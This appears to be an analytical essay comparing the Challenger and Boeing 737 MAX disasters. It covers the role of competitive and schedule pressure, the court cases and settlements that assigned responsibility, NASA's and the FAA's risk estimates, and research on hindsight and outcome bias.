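Pressure caused a decision if the decision would probably have gone the other way without it. By that test, the A320neo and American's order caused Boeing to put new engines on the 737, because months earlier Albaugh had told staff that Boeing would probably do something else. The training promise at least partly caused Boeing to refuse to add synthetic airspeed and to play down MCAS. The evidence that either competition or the training promise caused the single-sensor design is much weaker.

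For NASA, pressure is better described as a background condition, because it was present before every launch, including the ones NASA postponed. NASA had postponed Challenger's launch the day before the accident because of high winds. The 24-flight goal therefore cannot explain by itself why managers stopped for wind and not for cold. They had a launch rule for wind but none for the temperature of the joint, so stopping for cold meant winning an argument, which a tight schedule made harder.

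"Market pressure" also only partly describes what NASA faced. It wanted to offer competitive prices for launches, but it had no shareholders and could not go bankrupt. It depended on Congress for its budget and on the president for political support. Thiokol was closer to an ordinary business under pressure, and NASA was the customer it needed to keep.

Pressure is a poor excuse for Boeing and NASA because they helped create it. Boeing already had commitments for hundreds of aircraft when it signed the Southwest contract, and it announced its training promise before the FAA had ruled on it. NASA was struggling to deliver flights that it had offered. Airbus and Congress made these promises tempting, but Boeing and NASA chose to make them.

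NASA and Boeing both eventually withdrew their promises. After the Challenger accident, NASA postponed the next launch until after June 1987, and the House Committee on Science and Technology said this had removed some of the pressure on the people preparing the hardware. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

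## How courts and settlements assigned responsibility

Most of the legal cases over Challenger and the 737 MAX ended in settlements, so judges and juries decided much less about blame than the official inquiries did. Even when a case is not settled, a court rules only on the charges or claims before it, while accident investigators can list every cause they find.

### The Challenger settlements

In December 1986 the families of four of the seven crew members, Dick Scobee, Ellison Onizuka, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, settled with the federal government and Thiokol. The settlements cost about $7.7 million, of which Thiokol paid 60 percent and the government 40 percent. Thiokol and the government both wanted to avoid a trial, and they negotiated this split without admitting fault, so it is not a judgment of relative blame.

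The government also had a legal advantage unrelated to the O-ring failure, because members of the US armed forces and their families generally cannot sue it over injuries connected with military service. A federal court dismissed a claim by Jane Smith, the widow of Challenger's pilot, because her husband had been a serving Navy officer. The three remaining families settled with Thiokol.

NASA and Thiokol also avoided the question of liability in their dealings with each other. Thiokol's contract set a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused the loss of a shuttle. In 1987 the company instead agreed to a "voluntary" $10 million cut in its fee, and in return NASA did not make it accept legal liability.

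Nobody faced criminal charges over the Challenger launch. The FBI was investigating Thiokol by early 1987, but the court document that revealed this gave no details, and it was unclear whether the inquiry concerned the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Probing Builder of Challenger Boosters*.

### Boisjoly's suits against Thiokol

Roger Boisjoly, the seal specialist who had opposed the launch, sued Thiokol on the first anniversary of the accident. His two suits sought a total of $3 billion. In *Accountability*, Boisjoly said he wanted compensation for his lost salary and ruined career, and to warn other executives that they could not make irresponsible decisions that killed people. He thought there had been "zero accountability to date".

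In *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1988), Judge David Winder dealt with both of Boisjoly's suits together. In the first, Boisjoly sued for the harm to himself. Utah employees could generally claim only workers' compensation for an injury at work, unless the employer had meant to cause it. Deseret News' *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol* reported that Winder thought it "ridiculous" to suggest that Thiokol had recommended the launch in order to injure Boisjoly.

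Boisjoly brought the second suit on behalf of the United States, under a law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government. He argued in effect that Thiokol had falsely certified its motors as safe. Winder treated the certification as an engineering judgment, not a statement of fact that could be true or false. NASA's knowledge of the problem also made it harder to show fraud. The agency had years of reports on damaged O-rings, and its managers had heard Thiokol's engineers argue against the launch the evening before.

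Winder dismissed both suits with prejudice, so Boisjoly could not file them again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The dismissals are poor evidence that Thiokol behaved well, because Winder did not have to decide whether its launch recommendation was reasonable. Thiokol could have given terrible advice without intending to hurt Boisjoly or deceiving NASA.

### The 2021 fraud charge against Boeing

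The Boeing case was different because prosecutors could point to officials who had not been told about an important feature of MCAS. On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. Prosecutors alleged that two of Boeing's technical pilots had hidden from this group that MCAS could operate at low speeds. They did not have to prove that MCAS was badly designed or that anyone at Boeing expected a crash.

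The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* put the criminal case against Boeing on hold for three years, after which it would be dropped if Boeing had kept its promises. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of that, $243.6 million, was a criminal fine. Another $500 million was for the victims' families. The remaining $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines that had lost money during the grounding, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them.

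Prosecutors said the misconduct at Boeing was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. They acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the more powerful version of MCAS. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, later objected that prosecutors were blaming "midlevel test pilots" for a conspiracy that went to the top of the company, as quoted in Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024). Boeing's case never went to trial, so no jury heard the evidence for either account.

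### Forkner's acquittal

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot. They alleged that he learned in November 2016 that MCAS worked at low speeds, remarked on it in messages to a colleague, and kept it from the FAA. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for wider failings at Boeing. His acquittal fits that argument but does not prove it, because jurors had to acquit him if they had a reasonable doubt about any essential part of the charge. Boeing had admitted that Forkner and another pilot deceived the FAA on its behalf, yet the jury acquitted Forkner, the only one of the two to stand trial.

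### A ruling that the fraud caused the crashes

The victims' families learned of Boeing's deal only after it was done. US law entitles crime victims to confer with prosecutors, but the Justice Department argued that the people on the two aircraft were not victims of the crime it had charged. The families therefore had to show that deceiving the FAA had led to the deaths.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022), Judge Reed O'Connor agreed with them. He set out the chain of events in steps:

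1. Boeing's pilots hid the low-speed version of MCAS from the FAA's training group.
2. The group therefore approved computer-based training, when it would otherwise have required a flight simulator.
3. Regulators and airlines abroad followed the FAA, so pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia did not learn about MCAS.
4. Properly trained crews would have recognised the fault and landed safely.

Without the fraud, O'Connor concluded, "346 people would not have lost their lives in the crashes."

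The Justice Department, defending its agreement, replied that the badly fitted sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had broken the causal chain between the fraud and the crash. O'Connor answered that an event can have many causes, so the sensor did not rule out the fraud as another. The department also argued that everyone in aviation knew about MCAS by the time of the second crash. O'Connor was not persuaded, partly because Boeing employees had continued to mislead the FAA after the first crash.

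The second step is well supported, since the FAA did require simulator training once it had all the facts. The last step is weaker because it relied heavily on the opinion of one expert witness, a pilot, and neither Boeing nor the department offered contrary evidence. O'Connor also needed only to find the families' case more likely than not. Like the Indonesian investigators, who listed contributing factors without ranking them, he did not say whether the fraud mattered more than the single sensor or the hazard rating.

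O'Connor also had to decide whether the deaths were foreseeable. The department argued that the Boeing pilots had not understood what MCAS might do at low speed. He held that this did not matter, because they only had to recognise that misleading the FAA about training created a general danger. The ruling therefore offers little support for the view that people at Boeing foresaw the crashes and accepted them.

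The families won recognition as representatives of crime victims but little else. O'Connor found that prosecutors had violated the families' rights through legal error rather than bad faith, and that he had no power to change the agreement. At a hearing in January 2023, Boeing pleaded not guilty to the offence it had already admitted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

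### How the criminal case ended without a conviction

The door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. In May the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, which allowed prosecutors to revive the charge.

That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*, this was the first time prosecutors had linked Boeing's conduct over the crashes to its more recent assembly errors. O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024. He objected that Boeing could veto the government's choice of monitor and that the government would consider diversity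 when choosing.

The U.S. Department of Justice then gave up on a conviction and agreed to drop the charge in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May. Boeing would again admit the facts and pay the extra fine. It would also pay the families $444.5 million, or about $1.3 million for each person who died. Boeing would still have to spend $455 million on safety and compliance, though it could count anything it had spent since July 2024. It would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of having an independent monitor.

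O'Connor wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that this agreement failed "to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety. The government had claimed that it might lose at trial, partly because a jury had acquitted Forkner. O'Connor called this "unserious" because prosecutors held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive. He also thought the acquittal was weak evidence of how Boeing would fare at trial, because Forkner had blamed Boeing's culture, a defense Boeing could hardly use.

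The judge dismissed the case anyway, on 6 November 2025. Under earlier rulings, a judge who disagrees with prosecutors' request to dismiss a case can refuse it only if they are acting in bad faith, for example because they have taken a bribe. Some families wanted a trial and others supported the settlement. A lawyer for more than 60 families told the court that prosecutors had consulted them reasonably.

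Families who wanted a trial appealed and lost. On 31 March, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the Justice Department had respected the families' rights in 2025 and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The judges refused to consider the 2021 agreement because it had stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it. Cassell complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature and was now telling them it was too late. Curley reported in May, in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), that the court would not rehear the case.

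Boeing therefore has no conviction over the MAX, but it has twice admitted facts that amount to a crime and has promised not to contradict them in public.

### Directors and investors

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, on the company's behalf for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft. Such a claim requires shareholders to show that directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Mondaq (2021) quotes the judge, Morgan Zurn, as calling this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win.

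Zurn nevertheless let most of the case proceed. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), she ruled that the shareholders had made a sufficient case for both of their allegations, that the board had no real means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and that it then ignored the crash as a warning. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety until Boeing created one after the second crash. Zurn dismissed the claims against the company's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains.

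At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so Zurn did not find that the directors had neglected their duty. She never had to decide whether they had, because the directors settled that November for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, on whose behalf the shareholders had sued. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

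If the allegations were accurate, it is harder to accuse the board of amoral calculation, because directors who received no regular information about safety could not have weighed the danger of MCAS against profits before the first crash. They could still be to blame for not asking for that information.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over what Boeing told investors after the crashes. The SEC said that a month after the Lion Air crash Boeing had issued a statement, edited and approved by Muilenburg, that emphasised possible mistakes by the pilots and mechanics and assured the public that the MAX was safe. The statement left out that an internal review had already identified MCAS as a continuing safety issue and that Boeing was redesigning it.

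This is some of the strongest evidence that Boeing expressed more confidence in public between the crashes than its private assessment supported. It does not prove that Muilenburg lied, because the SEC accused him and Boeing only of negligence, and they settled without admitting or denying its findings. Private investors have had less success. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let investors sue as a group over Boeing's alleged concealment of safety problems with the MAX, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

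### Boeing's admission and the three jury verdicts

Relatives of people killed in the Ethiopian crash sued Boeing in Chicago. In November 2021 the company accepted sole responsibility for compensating them, without seeking money from the pilots, the airline or the maker of the sensor. It admitted that it had built an aircraft with an unsafe condition, which was a cause of their losses. In exchange, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

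Boeing's acceptance of liability was the clearest admission of blame in either disaster, and it conflicts with the argument that the Ethiopian crew were mainly at fault. The bargain also made sense for Boeing, because without a dispute over liability or a claim for punitive damages, lawyers had much less reason to question its engineers and executives in front of a jury. The jurors had only to decide how much each family should receive.

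Most families settled. Three cases reached a verdict:

| Date | Award | Person who died |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $28.45 million | Shikha Garg, a UN consultant |
| May 2026 | $49.5 million | A 24-year-old passenger |
| August 2026 | $29 million | Micheál Ryan, a UN worker aged 39 |

The May award was by far the largest. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt* reports it alongside the August award. Boeing had admitted the same fault in all three cases, and the juries were valuing different people's losses, so the larger award does not mean that the second jury thought Boeing had behaved worse.

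Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had turned down settlement offers because she wanted to hold Boeing accountable (Corry, 2026, *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker*). She had also led the families' unsuccessful appeal in the criminal case. Her suit, one of the last remaining over the crashes, produced a public verdict and a large award, but the jury did not have to decide who at Boeing had known what.

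### Why no court ruled on competition

None of these cases required a court to decide whether competition had caused the crashes. To convict Boeing of fraud, prosecutors had to show that its employees deceived the FAA, but not why. The Delaware case depended on what the directors did to monitor safety. Pressure from Airbus would not have excused a director from liability, so the parties had little reason to argue about it. Fault was not in dispute in the Chicago trials because Boeing had already admitted it.

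Prosecutors based the criminal fine on what Boeing had gained from the offence, as federal sentencing guidelines allowed. They used Boeing's own estimate of the cost of simulator training, $243.6 million, which falls within the range Boeing might have owed Southwest Airlines under its contract. The calculation does not show how much a rival influenced Boeing's behaviour.

Competition would meet O'Connor's first test of causation, because without the A320neo Boeing would probably not have built an aircraft that needed MCAS. But the law also requires a close enough connection between the harm and someone's wrongful act. Airbus did nothing wrong by selling a more efficient aircraft, nor did American Airlines by ordering it.

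Courts were even less likely to examine the political pressure on NASA, because the families had no realistic way to sue Congress for encouraging an ambitious flight rate. A trial against NASA or Thiokol might have brought out more evidence about how the schedule affected the launch decision, but the settlements made a trial unnecessary.

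## How far the risk estimates differed and why the higher ones lost

The rival accounts of blame depend on how likely the people in charge thought an accident was, which no court had to decide. A manager who honestly puts the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 has little reason to delay a launch, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 is knowingly taking a serious risk with seven lives. Both estimates had supporters at NASA. The FAA forecast more than a dozen future crashes of the 737 MAX and still let it fly.

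### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman compared NASA estimates of the odds of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the odds at around 1 in 100, and management put them as low as 1 in 100,000. At the lower figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

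The best evidence for the higher figure came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because that count included failures from early design errors that engineers had since fixed, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but he doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

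NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 study of whether the shuttle could safely carry a plutonium power source, they wrote that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also wrote that crewed programmes relied more on engineering judgment than on numerical probabilities. Feynman thought this was inconsistent, because NASA cited its history of success but refused to use the history of failures, and its own engineers judged the risk to be much higher.

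Nobody seems to have calculated the figure of 1 in 100,000. According to the online note *the numerology of risk in space flight*, Paté-Cornell and Dillon's (2001) history of risk analysis at NASA described it as an expert estimate of booster failure, made "without any formal systems analysis". If the figure was only for booster failure, the risk to the whole shuttle would have been about one in several thousand, and managers were closer to the engineers than Feynman thought. But he found management using the same figure for the main engines. A booster, an engine and a whole shuttle can't all have had the same risk, which suggests that the number was mostly a way of saying "very unlikely".

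*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* recounts that early risk estimates for the Apollo moon programme were disturbingly high, and that NASA stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. NASA also avoided such analysis for the shuttle.

The engineers also disagreed with one another. For the main engines, those at Marshall estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more. Since each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The estimates therefore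 differed partly according to whether the people making them had to vouch for the engines.

### A "safety factor" for a burned ring

Officials argued more specifically that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". On the cold flight of January 1985, hot gas had burned a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius.

Feynman explained the mistake by imagining a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, because a beam could have a hidden flaw or an unusually heavy lorry could cross. If the bridge opens and a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to burn at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed, and nobody could use that erosion to measure a margin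 of safety.

The test showed that a ring could survive more damage than NASA had seen on that flight. This was not reassuring, because a ring could leak without burning through, and engineers did not understand what caused the damage well enough to know how bad it could get. Their computer model used a formula fitted to data from a similar material. Some of those data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising, even without considering how the putty might direct the gas.

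Feynman found similar reasoning about cracked turbine blades in the main engines. NASA had adopted an FAA practice that required two samples to run for twice the certified time without failing. The FAA counted a crack as a failure. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Some people then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

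NASA held the shuttle's flight software to a stricter standard. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would and treated any error they found as serious. Feynman thought the quality of this work was excellent, so NASA was capable of being strict under the same schedule and budget.

### What 24 safe flights could show

If each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* flights is

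1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least one in 25 flights was about 22 percent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about 0.025 percent. NASA wanted to fly 24 times a year. At that rate, it should have expected to lose a shuttle about every four years by the engineers' estimate, and about every 4,000 years by the managers' estimate.

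Managers took comfort from the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last, but those flights were weak evidence for their risk estimate. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the risk of disaster was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as the managers estimated, but still 79 percent likely if the risk was 1 in 100. The run was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure from 50 percent to 56 percent. Nearly 300 safe flights would have been needed to favour that figure by 20 to 1.

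A single disaster is much stronger evidence than a single successful flight, because a disaster is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000. Even someone who was 99 percent sure of the lower figure before the first flight should have been only about 11 percent sure of it after Challenger.

Counting flights as safe or unsafe also ignores damage on flights that landed safely. O-rings had eroded on 14 of the 24 flights. For the overall risk to be 1 in 100,000, the chance of disaster on a flight with erosion could have been no more than about 1 in 58,000. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to justify such a low figure, but Feynman (1987) noted in a lecture that NASA took reassurance from each safe landing.

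### Later estimates and the shuttle's record

The engineers' figure was probably too low as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. She found that it did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports her estimates as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for some later ones. A news report on NASA's study, reposted by collectSPACE, instead gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, which included Challenger's last.

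The analysts made these estimates knowing how both shuttles had been lost. At the odds in the news report, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 7 percent. The early crews could have been that lucky, but the low figure suggests that 1 in 10 may be somewhat too high.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed risk assessment would have found just before Challenger's last flight. They thought the real risk was about five times higher than the assessment's result would have been, because the assessment would have missed or underrated some dangers. If the real risk was 1 in 10, NASA could have arrived at about 1 in 50 with the knowledge it had. That estimate would have been too low by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 10,000 for the managers' figure.

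But formal analysis did not guarantee a good answer. The predictions that Benjamin and colleagues collected included a risk of 1 in 35 and another of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so a manager who wanted a reassuring number could have found one.

NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to fix the risk precisely. If the risk was the same on every flight, the record is compatible with anything from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. It is not compatible with 1 in 100,000, because the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would then be about one in a million. By July 2005, NASA's own rough estimate had risen to about 1 in 100, according to The New York Times (2005). A spokesman attributed the increase to "a better understanding" of the shuttle. Working engineers had given Feynman roughly the same figure 19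 years earlier.

### The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX

The FAA calculated the risk, which NASA had avoided doing. Its analysts use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, to estimate how many accidents an uncorrected defect would cause. In outline, they multiply how often they expect the fault to occur by how often they expect it to lead to a crash and by how much they expect the fleet to fly.

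FAA staff completed the analysis for MCAS on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. They assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that, with the emergency directive in force, 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to a false activation within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). They estimated that there would be 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing never corrected MCAS. The House Transportation Committee puts the expected death toll at more than 2,900, including some people on the ground.

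The committee assumed the fleet would last 30 years and described the forecast as one fatal crash every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would mean one every three years. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. That comparison is imprecise because a fleet's forecast depends on how many aircraft it has.

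Boeing had also concluded that the fault was dangerous. On 15 November 2018, its safety review board classified the fault as a safety issue for the whole aircraft, replacing a different classification it had made nine days earlier. The board's slides appear in a hearing record published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The board judged that the chance of a wrong crew response causing the loss of an aircraft was greater than 1 in a billion per flight. That threshold is extremely strict, so exceeding it did not mean that Boeing expected another crash soon.

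### The risk before the fix

The forecast of 15 crashes makes the decision to keep flying look worse than it was, because it assumed MCAS would go uncorrected for 30 years, while the FAA expected Boeing to correct it by July 2019. For most of the time before that date, the fleet was also less than a tenth of its eventual size, so the crash rate forecast for 2019 was lower than the 30-year average of one every two years.

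The FAA's inputs allow a rough estimate of the risk in those months. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes over those 144,000 aircraft-years is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Boeing expected to have 560 MAXs in service before the fix. If the fleet averaged 420 aircraft from December to the end of July, it would have flown for 280 aircraft-years. Dividing 280 by 9,400 gives 0.03 expected crashes, or about a 3 percent chance of another crash before the fix. The chance of one by 10 March, the day of the Ethiopian crash, was about 1 percent.

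These figures assume that the risk per aircraft stays constant, and that the FAA was right about the pilots. The second assumption matters much more. If 1 crew in 100 fails and there are 15.4 crashes, the fault must occur about 1,540 times. Changing only the share of crews who fail gives very different results:

| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by the end of July 2019 |
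|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 26% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 78% |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. Two crews had faced the fault by December 2018, and one of them had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash between them was 2 percent. Neither crew had seen the directive, which might have helped them, but the crew that survived had help from an extra pilot. A Boeing test pilot's slow response in the simulator also counted against the 1-in-100 assumption, though the FAA apparently did not know about it.

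The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had followed its usual process but lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations. The most important input to the FAA's seemingly precise calculation was therefore a guess. HSToday reports that the inspector general also found the FAA had not updated its guidance on these assessments for more than a decade.

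The MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights when regulators grounded it, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Boeing's own guidelines treated a fault as a safety issue, whatever the size of the fleet, if the chance of catastrophe was above 1 in 10 million. The MAX's accident rate was about 20 times that threshold. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but they make the FAA's assumption about pilots look far too optimistic.

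### Why officials accepted the risk

The FAA presented the analysis to a review board in its Seattle certification office on 11 December 2018. On its form, the board repeated the emergency directive's warning of a crash but judged the risk to the fleet "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines received the new software. The officials were weighing a large risk, a 3 percent chance of a crash that would kill about 190 people, against the disruption of grounding hundreds of aircraft over a fault they thought pilots could handle.

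Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, defended the decision by telling Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later acknowledged in written answers, however, that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had activated MCAS, and that the agency had already decided that the design must change. A full investigation might still have found other causes, but the agency knew enough to calculate the risk from this one.

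It is unclear how far up the FAA the forecast went. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Interview of Ali Bahrami* (2019), Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the forecast's details. He also said he had played "very, very little" part in preparing the emergency directive, because the responsible office had followed its own procedures and sent him a recommendation. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known about the forecast.

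The agency later told Fox Business that it had taken the first crash seriously, citing the directive. It also said it had completed a second TARAM on 12 March 2019, based on the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian crash. It grounded the fleet the next day.

### How the higher estimates lost

Ullian's higher estimate never became part of NASA's decision to launch Challenger. Some officials knew about it and rejected it, but nobody is recorded as giving a probability in the teleconference before the launch. Marshall's managers asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. The managers had no calculation to support their own confidence either, and NASA's stated policy for crewed flights was to rely on judgment.

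A risk estimate of 1 in 100 might not have stopped the launch. It described an average flight, so it could justify grounding the shuttle or warning its passengers, but it applied equally to launches on warm days. The engineers needed to show how much the cold had increased the risk that morning. The lower estimate probably did more harm in the years before, when it made a redesign seem less urgent. Feynman thought its most serious effect was encouraging ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner.

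Richard Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first would support the charge of amoral calculation. The second is closer to honest error, although a manager who believes a figure that nobody has calculated is still partly to blame.

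By contrast, FAA staff wrote their estimate down, and a review board considered it and decided that the risk was tolerable for a few months. This is the closest officials came in either case to openly counting expected deaths and carrying on. But they were also requiring a fix, and by their own numbers another crash was unlikely before it arrived. Their worst mistake was trusting the estimate of how pilots would respond.

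Congress ordered an outside evaluation of the FAA's method after the crashes, and a National Academies of Sciences panel recommended 13 improvements in 2022. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA accepted the inspector general's separate recommendation to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

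## Whether the dangers could have been recognised before the disasters

NASA had two figures for the risk of losing a shuttle, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Readers today compare them knowing that the agency later lost two shuttles, which the people who relied on the figures in 1985 did not know. Honest error is a weak defence if those people could have recognised the danger from the evidence they had. But if the danger became obvious only afterwards, critics are blaming managers for failing to predict the future.

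### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of what the decision-maker knew. The two often occur together, but outcome bias can distort people's view of a decision even when they agree on how likely the outcome was.

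The classic study of hindsight is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of experiments he published in 1975. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some were told no ending, while others were told, in most cases falsely, that one of the four had happened. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than students who were told none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students told that Britain had won gave that ending an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 34 percent among students told no ending.

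Fischhoff told some students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still put its probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told it. When he asked others who knew the ending to guess what uninformed students had answered, which is close to what an accident inquiry has to do, the gap was 8.7 points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats. In the same way, a memo about Challenger's rubber seals can seem more important to readers who know that a seal failed.

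Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures. The wider literature supports a modest effect more firmly. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who do not. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small and which is about the same size in different units. Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and that attempts to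 reduce it had not worked.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge a decision by its outcome even when told the odds. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said outcomes should not count, but those seven had shown the bias too. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each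 of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect.

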